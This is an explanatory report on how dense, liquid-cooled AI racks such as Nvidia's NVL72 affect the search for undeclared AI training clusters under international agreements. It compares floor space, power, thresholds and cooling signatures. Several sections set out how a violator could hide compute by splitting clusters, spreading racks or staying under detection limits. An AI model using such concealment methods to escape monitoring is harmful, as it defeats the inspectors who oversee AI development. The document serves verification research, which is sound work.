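# Rack power density and liquid cooling as signs of undeclared AI clusters

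## Racks, cooling and the search for undeclared AI clusters

Companies train and run large AI models on clusters, which are groups of specialised chips that exchange data over fast links to work on one problem. Since 2024, the leading chips have come in cabinets that each draw about 120 kilowatts (kW), several times more than earlier cabinets, and are cooled mostly by liquid rather than air. Over the same period, researchers have been working out how governments could verify an international agreement limiting AI development. Verification would include finding clusters that nobody has reported.

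New high-density racks fit a given amount of computing into a smaller room, which may help someone hide an undeclared cluster. But they also need unusual cooling, a heavy power supply and specialised parts, which may reveal it.

### From chip to rack

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). A server is a single computer, a metal box containing a few accelerators, some ordinary processors, memory and network cards. A rack is a cabinet that holds servers one above another and supplies them with power.

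The servers in Nvidia's NVL72 rack are flat trays. Nvidia's user guide lists 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two ordinary processors, and nine trays of switches that route data between the GPUs. All 72 GPUs fit in a cabinet 60 centimetres wide, about 107 centimetres deep and 2.24 metres tall, according to Norton's *Case Study* (2025), a talk by an Nvidia mechanical engineer.

GPUs are packed closely together so that they can exchange data quickly. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so engineers split it across several, which have to keep exchanging results. In one common scheme, every GPU sends its results to every other GPU at every layer of the model (NVIDIA, 2024), and GPUs sit idle while they wait. Before the NVL72 rack, NVIDIA's fastest links joined at most eight GPUs, at 900 gigabytes per second each. The NVL72 joins 72 at twice that speed, through more than 5,000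 copper cables.

Copper is cheap and uses little power, but high-speed signals fade quickly in it. Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics*, put the reach of a plain copper cable at about one metre at current speeds and expect it to fall to tens of centimetres once speeds double. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) gives a current reach of just under a metre. So the 72 GPUs have to be very close to their switches.

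Optical fibre would relax that limit, but it has drawbacks. Bernadskiy and colleagues cite an Nvidia estimate that optical links would have used 20 kW of the rack's 120 kW, and *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) mentions reports of failure rates up to a hundred times those of short copper cables. The Chinese company Huawei nevertheless used optical links to join up to 384 accelerators. High density is therefore a design choice, though there are strong engineering reasons for it.

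### Why air stops being enough

Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. In most data centres, racks produce little enough heat for fans and air conditioners to remove. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked operators for the most common rack density at their site. The answers averaged just over 11 kW, or 7.8 kW excluding a few very dense sites, and only 24% of operators had any racks at 30 kW or above.

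If air warms by 15°C as it passes through a rack, each cubic metre carries off about 18 kilojoules. A 10 kW rack then needs a little over half a cubic metre of air per second, and a 120 kW rack needs 6.6. Spread over the whole front of an NVL72 cabinet, that air would move at nearly 5 metres per second, and much faster in the narrow gaps between components. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of the flow, so pushing twelve times the air through the same gaps takes more than a thousand times the power. For the same warming, water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as an equal volume of air, so two litres per second could cool the 120 kW rack.

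According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), air cooling alone becomes impractical at roughly 20 to 30 kW per rack. Designers can exceed this limit by leaving more room for air. But air-cooled trays are taller, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out, so fewer fit in a rack and the cables between them grow longer. Direct-to-chip liquid cooling, in which coolant flows through metal plates fixed to the chips, allows thinner trays, which keep the cables short enough to be copper. In the system described in NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, liquid cools the GPUs and processors, while fans still cool the rest of the rack.

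### Density, power and computing capacity

Power density is the electrical power drawn per rack, or sometimes per square metre of floor. It is easy to confuse power density, a site's total power and its computing capacity. An agreement would most likely limit computing capacity.

A common unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, an accelerator from 2022. Capacity is usually measured as peak speed on 8-bit numbers without sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros. By that measure, Nvidia's *DGX GB200* page gives 360 petaflops (360 million billion operations per second) for a GB200 NVL72 rack. An H100 reaches about 2 petaflops, so the rack counts as roughly 180 H100-equivalents.

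The quantities are related as follows:

computing capacity = number of racks × kilowatts per rack × H100-equivalents per kilowatt

A site's IT power is the number of racks times the kilowatts per rack. It covers the computing equipment but not cooling or electrical losses. For a given capacity and type of chip, IT power is the same however tightly the owner packs the racks. For example, GB200 hardware equivalent to 10,000 H100s fills about 55 racks at 130 kW per rack and draws a little over 7 megawatts. Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* datasheet gives an operating range of 125 to 135 kW per rack. If the owner could spread the same chips over 10 kW racks, they would fill about 720 racks and draw the same power.

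Real products fit this fairly well. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes a rack of four DGX B300 servers, with eight recent accelerators each, that draws about 56 kW. That rack has less than half the power density of Supermicro's NVL72, but it draws a similar amount per accelerator, 1.75 kW compared with 1.7 to 1.9 kW.

Much of the confusion about hiding clusters comes from mixing up rack density, efficiency and total power. Newer chips are both more tightly packed and more efficient, but the savings in electricity come from the efficiency. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year in performance per watt. Over three years, that would cut the power needed for a fixed amount of computing to a quarter, even if racks got no denser. A gigawatt campus has to get rid of the same amount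 of heat whether its racks are dense or sparse, so its rows of cooling machinery don't prove that dense racks are conspicuous.

### Why checking declared clusters is not enough

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe verification as a contest between a Prover, who wants to show compliance, and a Verifier, who checks it. The Prover declares its large clusters and what it uses them for. The Verifier then has to establish that the declared uses are described truthfully and obey the rules, and also that there are no large undeclared uses. An undeclared use could be a secret job on a known cluster, or it could run on a cluster that is itself undeclared. Such a cluster might stand alone or sit inside a known data centre. (In their terms the cluster is the equipment and the data centre is the building.)

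A covert cluster here means a group of accelerators hidden from the parties to an agreement or its inspectors. Rack density matters mainly for finding covert clusters, because inspectors with access to a declared cluster can count its chips however many racks they fill.

A verification regime has to search for undeclared clusters because a rational violator will cheat wherever detection is least likely. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it at the regime's weakest point. Even perfect monitoring of every declared chip would miss chips in a warehouse that inspectors don't know about.

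*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how much hardware might be out of sight, using the research group Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch could name the owning company for 15.7 million of them, but had identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the others, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Most of those are probably in ordinary use by companies that don't publish inventories, so the figure is better read as a rough upper limit on what someone could have hidden. If inspectors also tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to do the search only once, when the agreement began.

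The size of the smallest cluster the agreement covers matters a great deal. Baker and colleagues focus on computing power equal to thousands of high-end chips. One proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would monitor anything above 16 H100s, less than a tenth of the computing power of a single NVL72 rack.

### Signatures and what they can establish

A signature is an observable trace that helps distinguish an AI cluster from other buildings or activities. The more often the same trace appears elsewhere, the less useful it is. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government survey in which 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller buildings. They estimate that a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres, so an array of cooling towers beside a building that small would stand out. It would not prove that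 the building held an AI cluster, because 3% of 10,000 small buildings is still 300 buildings with a tower, though many of those may be modest rooftop units.

A searcher has three tasks. The first is to find the site among all the buildings in a country. The second is to recognise it as an AI cluster rather than, say, a cold store, a cryptocurrency mine or a data centre that handles bank records. This is hard even for known data centres, since more than 80% of data centre power went to work other than AI in 2024, according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. The third is to confirm that the cluster is running, since a finished hall may stand empty for months.

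Evidence that is good for one task can be useless for another. A steady electrical load shows that something is running, but it could as easily be a cryptocurrency mine as an AI cluster. An invoice for NVL72 racks almost certainly identifies the equipment but may not show where it went. A searcher who completes all three tasks still doesn't know what the cluster is computing, and Baker and colleagues call it "a large leap" to get there from knowing where the cluster is.

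### The compactness claim

According to the compactness claim, denser hardware makes covert clusters easier to hide because they are smaller. No single source sets out the whole argument, but its premises appear across the literature on verification. In its strongest form it runs like this:

1. A violator needs a certain amount of computing capacity, not a certain kind of building.

2. Denser racks fit that capacity into less space. About 28 NVL72 racks hold 5,000 H100-equivalents, and the cabinets alone would cover some 18 square metres.

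3. Smaller things are harder to find. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, make this point about miniaturisation in general: to show that something is not happening anywhere, one has to search everywhere it could fit. (Their own example is a transmitter smuggled into a data centre, not a hidden cluster.) Koopmanschap and Barten apply the idea to buildings. As a facility shrinks it looks more ordinary, and the number of candidate buildings grows.

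4. A small cluster needs no special site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) rates an ordinary industrial building as easier for concealment than the seabed or a mine, since equipment can arrive in normal shipments and nobody wonders why staff come and go.

5. A violator can divide a large cluster into small ones. Scher and Thiergart imagine 20 sites of 5,000 H100s doing the work of one site with 100,000. They think a state could probably hide each of the 20, if it had the chips, and that even a cost penalty of 30% would not deter it.

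Of the factors considered here, rack density itself changes only the space a cluster needs. Dividing a cluster among several sites would also help a violator with sparse racks, although dense racks make it easier to find room for small sites.

### The conspicuousness claim

According to the conspicuousness claim, denser hardware makes covert clusters easier to find, because of its special cooling, power and purchasing needs. Its strongest form also takes five premises:

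1. The violator will use dense racks. The leading accelerators come in them, and the fast links are worth having: Nvidia advertises up to four times faster training of very large models than with its previous generation.

2. Racks at 120 kW need liquid cooling, for the reasons above.

3. The heat then has to leave the building through large outdoor machinery. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* ties this directly to density. In a building with so much heat in so little space, Epoch argues, blowing air out through the walls will not do, so the cooling equipment has to stand outside, where satellites can photograph it.

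4. The mismatch between the building and its equipment is itself a signature. Several megawatts of cooling and power supply look normal beside a large factory and strange beside a small warehouse. Since denser racks produce the same heat from less floor, they make the mismatch worse.

5. The parts are specialised, and buying them leaves records. The NVL72 needs coolant manifolds and a power bar that carries 1,400 amps, twice the existing standard. Nvidia named more than 40 companies making infrastructure for this generation of hardware, a list short enough for investigators to work through. A commentary in War on the Rocks makes the broader case that a training cluster is a physical industrial installation with a concentrated supply chain, which gives monitors something to hold on to.

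Both claims could be true. A dense cluster might be harder to notice among ordinary buildings but easier to recognise on close inspection, or the stronger effect might depend on whether the cluster exceeds a particular size. A violator who finds 120 kW racks too conspicuous may be able to buy 56 kW racks instead, and Scher and Thiergart think it plausible that high-performance chips suited to air cooling will stay available. The violator could then use dense racks only when they help avoid detection.

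## How much floor space, weight and power a denser cluster needs

Manufacturers publish most of the numbers needed to calculate how much smaller a denser cluster is. A sensible baseline is the DGX H100, an air-cooled Nvidia server with eight H100 accelerators. Nvidia recommends mounting four of these servers to a rack. The table compares such a rack with three generations of NVL72 rack.

| | DGX H100 (four servers) | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
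|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 32 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Power | 40.8 kW | 120–135 kW | 135 kW, peaks to 155 kW | about 180 kW (derived) |
| Width × depth | 0.8 × 1.2 m | 0.6 × 1.07 m | 0.6 × 1.07 m | about the same |
| Weight | 680 kg | similar to GB300 | over 880 kg | about 2 tonnes |
| Peak 8-bit speed, no sparsity | 63 petaflops | 360 petaflops | 360 petaflops | 1,260 petaflops |
| H100-equivalents | 32 | 182 | 182 | 637 |
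| Status, late 2026 | older generation | in use since 2024 | on sale | shipping since 2026 |

The first column comes from a design guide by NVIDIA (2023), which gives a maximum of 10.2 kW per server. NVIDIA says in the guide that these servers run continuously at or near their peak on AI work, so the maximum is a fair estimate of the power they draw. For the GB200 rack, the lower figure is from NVIDIA's *Hardware* page and the upper figure is the top of Supermicro's range. Lenovo puts its GB300 rack at 135 kW.

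Nvidia usually quotes speeds with sparsity, so the table halves most of its figures. The table doesn't halve the figure for Vera Rubin, the newest rack, because that figure already excludes sparsity. For H100-equivalents, the table uses the exact value of 1.979 petaflops per H100 from Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

The power draw of the Vera Rubin rack is the least certain figure here. Nvidia's product page gives no figure per rack, but it lists 40,000 Rubin accelerators for a 100 MW site, which works out to 2.5 kW each, or 180 kW for a rack of 72. The rack would draw less than that if the 100 MW includes cooling and other equipment, but more at full load if the 100 MW assumes software that keeps racks below their maximum power. Supermicro's cooling system for these racks can handle up to 360 kW per rack, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8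 МВт* (2026), but that is the cooling system's limit and probably well above what the rack draws.

Published weights are incomplete too. Lenovo lists the GB300 rack's parts separately. The empty cabinet, 18 compute trays, nine switch trays and two management switches add up to about 880 kg, not counting power supplies, copper cabling, pipework and coolant. The only figure for Vera Rubin is two tonnes for Dell's version, from a ServerNews headline. The footprint has hardly changed, since Vera Rubin uses the same cabinet design as the previous Blackwell generation, according to notes by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood.

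Supermicro began shipping Vera Rubin racks in September 2026. Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres, tells its customers to expect later racks to move toward 1 MW.

### A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents

This cluster needs 1,250 H100 servers, which draw 12.75 MW at 10.2 kW each and fill 313 racks at four to a rack. Matching them takes 55 GB200 racks, which draw 6.6 to 7.4 MW across the range in the table, or 55 GB300 racks, which draw 7.4 MW. It takes 16 Vera Rubin racks, which draw about 2.9 MW.

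The floor area for each rack includes a share of the aisles. Each row shares the aisles in front and behind with neighbouring rows, so a rack takes up its own depth plus half the width of each aisle. Nvidia's design guide recommends at least 1.22 metres for the cold aisle, where air enters the racks, and requires at least 0.91 metres for the hot aisle behind them. At these minimum widths, a DGX H100 rack of the recommended width takes up about 1.8 square metres, and an NVL72 rack about 1.3 if its aisles are the same width. Gangways at the ends of the rows would add a little to both.

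| 10,000 H100-equivalents | DGX H100 | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 10,000 | 3,960 | 1,152 |
| Compute racks | 313 | 55 | 16 |
| Power of those racks | 12.8 MW | 6.6–7.4 MW | about 2.9 MW |
| Weight | 213 tonnes | 49–110 tonnes | about 32 tonnes |
| Floor area with aisles | 570 m² | 70 m² | 20 m² |

(The weight range for GB200 runs from the sum of Lenovo's parts to two tonnes per rack.)

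Going from H100s to GB200 racks cuts the number of racks nearly sixfold and the floor area about eightfold. Some of the saving in floor area comes from the GB200 racks being narrower. With the narrowest racks Nvidia allows, the H100 cluster would need about 430 square metres, and the reduction in floor area would be sixfold. Power and heat fall by only 42 to 48%.

The fall in racks is the product of two separate gains:

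fall in number of racks = gain in computing per kilowatt × gain in kilowatts per rack

With GB200, the cluster shrinks by a factor of roughly 5.7, the product of a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency and a 3.1-fold gain in density. With Vera Rubin, it shrinks by a factor of about 20, the product of a 4.5-fold gain in efficiency and a 4.4-fold gain in density. Density therefore accounts for more of the shrinkage than efficiency does with GB200, and for about half of it with Vera Rubin. The saving in electricity comes entirely from efficiency.

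Racks can become denser without becoming more efficient. By Nvidia's and Lenovo's figures, the GB300 rack draws about 12% more power than the GB200 rack for the same 8-bit speed, so it is denser but slightly less efficient on this measure. The buyer mainly gains memory, with 279 gigabytes per accelerator instead of 186.

Vera Rubin's lead also depends heavily on 8-bit arithmetic, so a violator whose methods needed 16 bits would gain far less from the newest racks. At 16 bits, an H100 runs at half its 8-bit speed, and so do the Blackwell chips in the GB200. A Vera Rubin rack drops much further, from 1,260 petaflops to 288. At that speed it matches about 290 H100s, so the cluster would need 35 racks and 6.3 MW, hardly less power than with GB200. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit measure because, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers.

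By contrast, the fast links inside the rack could make a cluster more compact than its size in H100-equivalents suggests. Peak 8-bit speed per accelerator rose only about 2.5 times from the H100 to the GB200, but NVIDIA advertises a fourfold gain in training speed. If that gain held in practice, around 35 GB200 racks would do the work of 10,000 H100s. However, the fourfold figure is a manufacturer's projection for a favourable case, with 32,768 accelerators working on a single very large model.

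A cluster with ten times the capacity needs about ten times as much of everything. For 100,000 H100-equivalents, H100 servers need 3,125 racks, 5,700 square metres and 128 MW. GB200 needs 550 racks, 700 square metres and 66 to 74 MW, and Vera Rubin needs 158 racks, 200 square metres and about 28 MW. Nvidia and Noetra Corp. are planning a Japanese national facility of this order, with 27,500 Rubin accelerators. These would fill 382 racks, provide about 243,000 H100-equivalents and draw perhaps 69 MW. The same capacity in H100 servers would take about 7,600 racks and 310 MW.

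These differences affect any search method whose limits are in megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 MW and 10,000 H100-equivalents as the same size of facility, which is roughly right for H100s. With Vera Rubin, 10 MW supports about 35,000 H100-equivalents. If satellite imagery still can't reliably find sites smaller than 10 MW, a site just under that limit can hold more than three times as much computing with Vera Rubin as with H100s.

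### The same chips in more racks

Nvidia's DGX H100 guide isolates the effect of density by spreading the same 32 servers over different numbers of racks. The servers fill eight racks at four per rack, 16 racks at two per rack, and 32 racks at one per rack. Power per rack falls from 40.8 kW to 20.4 kW and then 10.2 kW, but the total stays at 326.4 kW.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need 313, 625 or 1,250 racks, depending on how densely the racks are packed, and would take up about 570, 1,130 or 2,270 square metres. All three layouts draw 12.75 MW and give off the same amount of heat, so measuring the electricity entering the site could not distinguish the three. Measuring the heat leaving the site could at most show that it came from a larger area in the less dense layouts.

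Operators do spread hardware out like this, usually because an older building can't cool dense racks. In one example in the guide, a block of servers gives off 358 kW in part of a hall that can remove only 260 kW. Leaving an empty rack position between the server racks makes 460 kW of cooling available without changing how the servers run. A violator can therefore choose a hall with weak cooling per square metre for dense hardware, provided that it has spare floor space and enough cooling overall.

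Cable lengths limit how far apart the servers can be spread. Nvidia allows at most 50 metres between a DGX H100 server and its nearest network switch, and recommends 30. Links between switches can run to 500 metres, so groups of racks could sit in different rooms or in neighbouring buildings. The NVL72's copper links keep all 72 accelerators in one rack, so its owner can leave gaps between racks but can't spread the accelerators across more of them. With a rack-sized space left empty beside each one, the 55 GB200 racks would take up about 140 square metres instead of 70, still a quarter of what the H100 racks need.

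Dense racks indirectly reduce electricity use because they need liquid cooling, which uses less power for fans and refrigeration. Supermicro, which sells the equipment, advertises savings of up to 40% on a data centre's electricity bill, though this is a best case. An owner could also cool sparse racks with liquid, so the saving comes from the cooling method. It doesn't reduce the power used by the chips themselves, which is the largest part of the load.

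### What does not shrink

A cluster also needs racks for network switches, storage and management servers. Nvidia adds two of these racks for every block of 32 DGX H100 servers, so the 10,000-H100 cluster needs about 78 more racks, for a total of 391 on about 700 square metres.

These supporting racks take up a larger share of the room when the hardware is denser. In Vertiv's published design for GB200 systems, each group draws 1,152 kW. Eight compute racks at 130 kW each use 1,040 kW, and the remaining 112 kW matches eight support racks at 14 kW each. The layout also has two positions with no computing load, which brings the group to 18 positions. At that ratio, 55 compute racks need a hall with about 124 rack positions, covering 160 square metres. The whole hall is then four to five times smaller than the H100 hall, compared with eight times for the compute racks alone.

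Supporting equipment uses less power than its floor space suggests. Epoch AI adds 14% to the power of the AI servers to cover it. Nvidia allows its customers a larger margin, with 1.2 MW for a block of eight GB200 racks that draw about 0.96 MW. To account for cooling and electrical losses as well, Epoch AI assumes that a site's peak demand is 1.2 to 1.4 times its IT power, depending on who runs the site. With these allowances, the H100 cluster needs a supply of 17 to 20 MW, and the GB200 cluster needs 9 to 12 MW.

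The rest of the site's equipment scales with that supply. Vertiv's design connects its racks to battery-backed power supplies rated at 1,700 kilovolt-amperes, distribution units rated at 600, a main switchboard, a generator and chillers. Engineers size each of these for the load in kilowatts, so packing the same load into fewer cabinets doesn't make the transformers or outdoor cooling equipment smaller.

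By a rough calculation, replacing H100s with GB200s cuts the building's floor area by a little over half, although the number of compute racks falls nearly sixfold. This assumes that Koopmanschap and Barten's 2,000 square metres for 10,000 H100-equivalents describes a building full of H100s. The hall would fill about 700 square metres, leaving 1,300 for electrical rooms, indoor cooling equipment, storage and staff. If the hall shrinks to 160 square metres and everything else shrinks in line with power, the GB200 version needs a building of nearly 900 square metres.

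A denser cluster is smaller, but its building shrinks much less than the rack count does, which weakens the compactness claim. This example also weakens the conspicuousness claim, that dense racks produce a glaring mismatch between a small building and its large cooling plant. Heat per square metre rises steeply around the compute racks, from about 22 kW to 100 kW, but averaged over the whole building it rises only from about 7 kW to 9 kW. Putting the electrical equipment outdoors in containers would change the result by making the building smaller and the yard fuller. An owner worried about the mismatch could also rent a bigger building.

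### One rack and the proposed thresholds

How much this helps a violator depends on the agreement's threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, sets the limit at 16 H100s, the lowest in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) each set two limits in operations per second. Owners need a licence for a cluster above the lower limit, and clusters above the higher limit are prohibited. The table converts these limits into numbers of racks, using peak 8-bit speed.

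| Threshold | H100-equivalents | DGX H100 racks | GB200 racks | Vera Rubin racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 16 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Miotti and colleagues, licence (10¹⁷ per second) | 51 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| Aguirre, licence (10¹⁸) | 505 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Miotti and colleagues, prohibition (10¹⁹) | 5,053 | 158 | 28 | 8 |
| Aguirre, prohibition (10²⁰) | 50,530 | 1,579 | 278 | 79 |

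One Vera Rubin rack is at about 40 times the lowest limit, and two Rubin accelerators are enough to exceed it. A single compute tray, less than five centimetres tall, holds four accelerators.

At a threshold of 16 H100s, rack density makes almost no difference to how easily a cluster can be hidden. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary air-cooled servers, which together weigh 260 kg, draw about 20 kW and leave most of a cabinet empty. They would already fit in a back room. Newer chips cut the power to about 5 kW, but a search for buildings would probably miss the older servers too.

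Density matters more at the higher limits. Just below Miotti and colleagues' prohibition threshold, a violator using H100s would need about 158 racks, which take up nearly 290 square metres before any supporting equipment. With Vera Rubin, it would need about eight compute racks, which take up about 10 square metres. Lockwood reports that Nvidia supplies these systems in standard blocks of eight racks, so a single block would be almost exactly at the threshold. It would still draw around 1.4 MW, far more than an ordinary office or shop.

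Some proposals also limit the total number of operations in a training run, so running time matters too. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations. If training achieves 40% of peak speed, a rack of four DGX H100 servers would take about 15 months to reach that limit. A GB200 rack would take 80 days, and a Vera Rubin rack 23 days. The other two proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, which a Vera Rubin rack would take more than 60 years to reach, so a violator who wanted to finish quickly would still need hundreds of them.

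## How liquid-cooled heat leaves the rack and the building

A cluster that draws 7 MW of electricity releases 7 MW of heat for as long as it runs. Liquid cooling changes the heat's route out of the building and the kind of machine that finally releases it. That machine is usually the only part of the cooling system visible from outside.

### From the chip to the outdoor equipment

Heat passes from the chip into the metal plate on it, called a cold plate, and then into the coolant. The coolant in Nvidia's Rubin racks is 75% water and 25% propylene glycol, an antifreeze, according to *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog. A manifold, a pipe with a connection for each tray in the rack, supplies coolant to the cold plates and collects it once it is hot.

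The hot coolant then flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. Inside the exchanger, thin metal walls separate the coolant from the building's water, so heat crosses but the liquids don't mix. The coolant returns to the racks, and the building's water carries the heat to outdoor equipment.

CDUs take up little room. Supermicro sells a 250 kW unit that fits inside the rack and can cool one GB200 rack. The larger unit in Supermicro's *In-Row CDU* datasheet stands in the row and handles up to 1.8 MW. It measures 1 by 1.3 metres and is 2 metres tall. Five of these could serve the 55 GB200 racks that match 10,000 H100s.

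Blackwell racks, unlike Rubin racks, still use fans for part of their cooling, so some of their heat goes into the air rather than the liquid. *What does NVIDIA Rubin really mean for data centre cooling?* (Haddon, 2026) reports that Compass Datacenters, which builds data centres for large cloud companies, now designs for 80% liquid and 20% air cooling. With that split, a 130 kW rack would release 26 kW into the room, more than twice the total heat from an average rack. A Blackwell hall therefore needs both liquid and air cooling systems.

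### How much liquid and air the heat needs

One formula covers every step of the chain:

heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a substance by one degree. It is about 4.19 kilojoules for water and 1.0 for air. For a 120 kW rack and a rise of 15°C:

- water: 120 ÷ (4.19 × 15) = 1.9 kilograms per second, which is 1.9 litres
- air: 120 ÷ (1.005 × 15) = 8.0 kilograms per second, which is 6.6 cubic metres

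Water holds only about four times as much heat as air per kilogram. The rest of its advantage as a coolant comes from its density, since a kilogram of water fills one litre and a kilogram of air fills more than 800.

Coolant must flow faster to remove the same heat with a smaller temperature rise. According to Parker's figures, coolant enters a Rubin rack at up to 45°C and leaves at roughly 55°C. With a rise of 10°C, a 180 kW rack needs 4.3 litres of water per second, or slightly more of the glycol mixture.

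The same formula applies outdoors. Unless the heat evaporates water or goes into a river or a heating network, it ends up warming air. If that air warms by 15°C, the 120 kW rack still needs 6.6 cubic metres of it per second, and a megawatt of heat needs about 55. With liquid cooling, this air doesn't have to pass through the rack, but outdoor fans still have to move it.

### Chillers, cooling towers and dry coolers

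An air-cooled chiller works like a large refrigerator. The building's water passes its heat to a refrigerant, a compressor raises the refrigerant's temperature above that of the outdoor air, and fans blow air across the hot coils. A chiller can therefore make water colder than the outdoor air. The largest model in a range from Trane (2026), an American maker of cooling equipment, removes about 2.3 to 3 MW. It is 17 metres long, 3 metres wide and 2.7 metres tall. Its footprint is 17 to 23 square metres per megawatt, not counting the space between units. From above, it looks like a long box with rows of fans, 36 in all. It consumes no water and leaves no plume.

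A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water. An open tower sprays the building's warm water through a stream of air. Some of the water evaporates, and the rest collects at the bottom, cooler. A closed tower keeps the building's water inside coils and sprays separate water over them. The tower often removes heat from a water-cooled chiller indoors, but if the coolant can be warm enough, no chiller is needed.

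Evaporating a kilogram of water at 30°C absorbs about 2,430 kilojoules of heat, nearly forty times as much as warming it by 15°C, so cooling towers can be compact. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI attributes about 210 MW of cooling to seven towers, or 30 MW each. Their fan openings total 1.6 square metres per megawatt, and the towers probably take up a few square metres per megawatt. Smaller towers are less compact. The module in Supermicro's *Water Cooling Tower* datasheet covers 8.4 square metres. Supermicro advertises systems from 1 MW upward but doesn't say how much heat one module removes.

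In exchange, towers need a steady supply of water. Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation alone takes about 1.5 litres. Actual use varies with the weather, and operators must also drain some water to flush out minerals. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) simulated liquid-cooled data centres with closed towers in 57 cities and found a range of 0.38 to 2.63 litres per kilowatt-hour. Parker's figure for conventional tower systems, 2.6 million US gallons per megawatt per year, is about 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour. The rule of thumb in Trane's *Rethinking Water Usage in Data Centers* (2026) gives about twice that. At Parker's rate, the 7.4 MW GB200 cluster would use about 200 cubic metres a day, enough to show up in a water company's records. The air leaving a tower is also nearly saturated with moisture, so a white plume can form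 above it in cold or humid weather.

A dry cooler is a radiator in which liquid flows through finned coils while fans blow outdoor air across them, with no refrigeration and normally no evaporation. One Supermicro module has the footprint of a 40-foot shipping container, 12.2 by 2.45 metres, and weighs 26 tonnes. Supermicro gives only a range of capacities for the whole system, but if one module removes 1 MW, the smallest capacity offered, dry coolers need about 30 square metres per megawatt. Air would then pass through the unit at just under 2 metres per second, which is plausible for a radiator. Trane agrees that dry coolers take up a lot of ground.

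| | Air-cooled chiller | Cooling tower | Dry cooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of releasing heat | refrigeration, then air | evaporation | air |
| Coldest water it can supply | colder than outdoor air | can be colder than outdoor air, if the air is dry | a few degrees warmer than outdoor air |
| Ground area per megawatt | 17–23 m² | roughly 3–8 m², plus any chillers indoors | perhaps 30 m² |
| Appearance from above | long box with rows of fans | taller unit with one or two large fans | long box with rows of fans |
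| Visible plume | no | in cold or humid weather | no |
| Water per kilowatt-hour | none | 0.4–2.6 litres | none, unless it has sprays |

Many products fit more than one of these categories. Some dry coolers, including Supermicro's, can spray water into the incoming air during hot weather. Trane estimates that such sprays use 70 to 80% less water than an open tower and reduce the number of units a site needs. Vertiv sells a machine of 850 to 2,600 kW that works as a radiator in cool weather and as a chiller in hot weather. Someone looking at it from above would have trouble telling how often its compressor runs.

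### Why warmer coolant removes the need for chillers

Without refrigeration, heat flows only from warmer to cooler objects. On a 35°C afternoon, a dry cooler can't bring water down to 30°C, so a cluster that needs 30°C water also needs a chiller or a tower. If the chips can take water at 45°C, the water is 10°C warmer than the air, and a large enough dry cooler is sufficient.

Zhang and colleagues calculated how warm the coolant must be for a site to run without chillers for at least 99.5% of the year, or all but 44 hours. In all 19 of the world's climate zones, 33°C was enough with evaporative towers and 49°C with dry coolers. Of the 57 cities studied, only Abu Dhabi needed slightly warmer coolant, at 34°C with towers and 50°C with dry coolers. At Rubin's limit of 45°C, dry coolers alone would be enough on 77% of the world's land area.

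Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in January 2026 that Rubin could run without water chillers, and shares in several makers of cooling equipment fell by more than 5%. The engineers Haddon interviewed were less impressed. The head of LiquidStack, a cooling company, said that Blackwell systems already took water at up to 40°C, and another supplier had built GB200 installations for 44°C. Zhang and colleagues calculate that dry coolers suffice on 71% of land with water at 40°C, and that raising the temperature to 45°C adds only six percentage points.

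Rubin racks have no fans, which may matter more than those five degrees. A Blackwell rack's fans need reasonably cool air, so its hall needs some refrigeration in hot weather even if the liquid loop does not. Parker writes that nothing in a Rubin rack depends on cool air. Storage and other supporting equipment may still need it, but that equipment accounts for only about a tenth of the load in Vertiv's GB200 layout.

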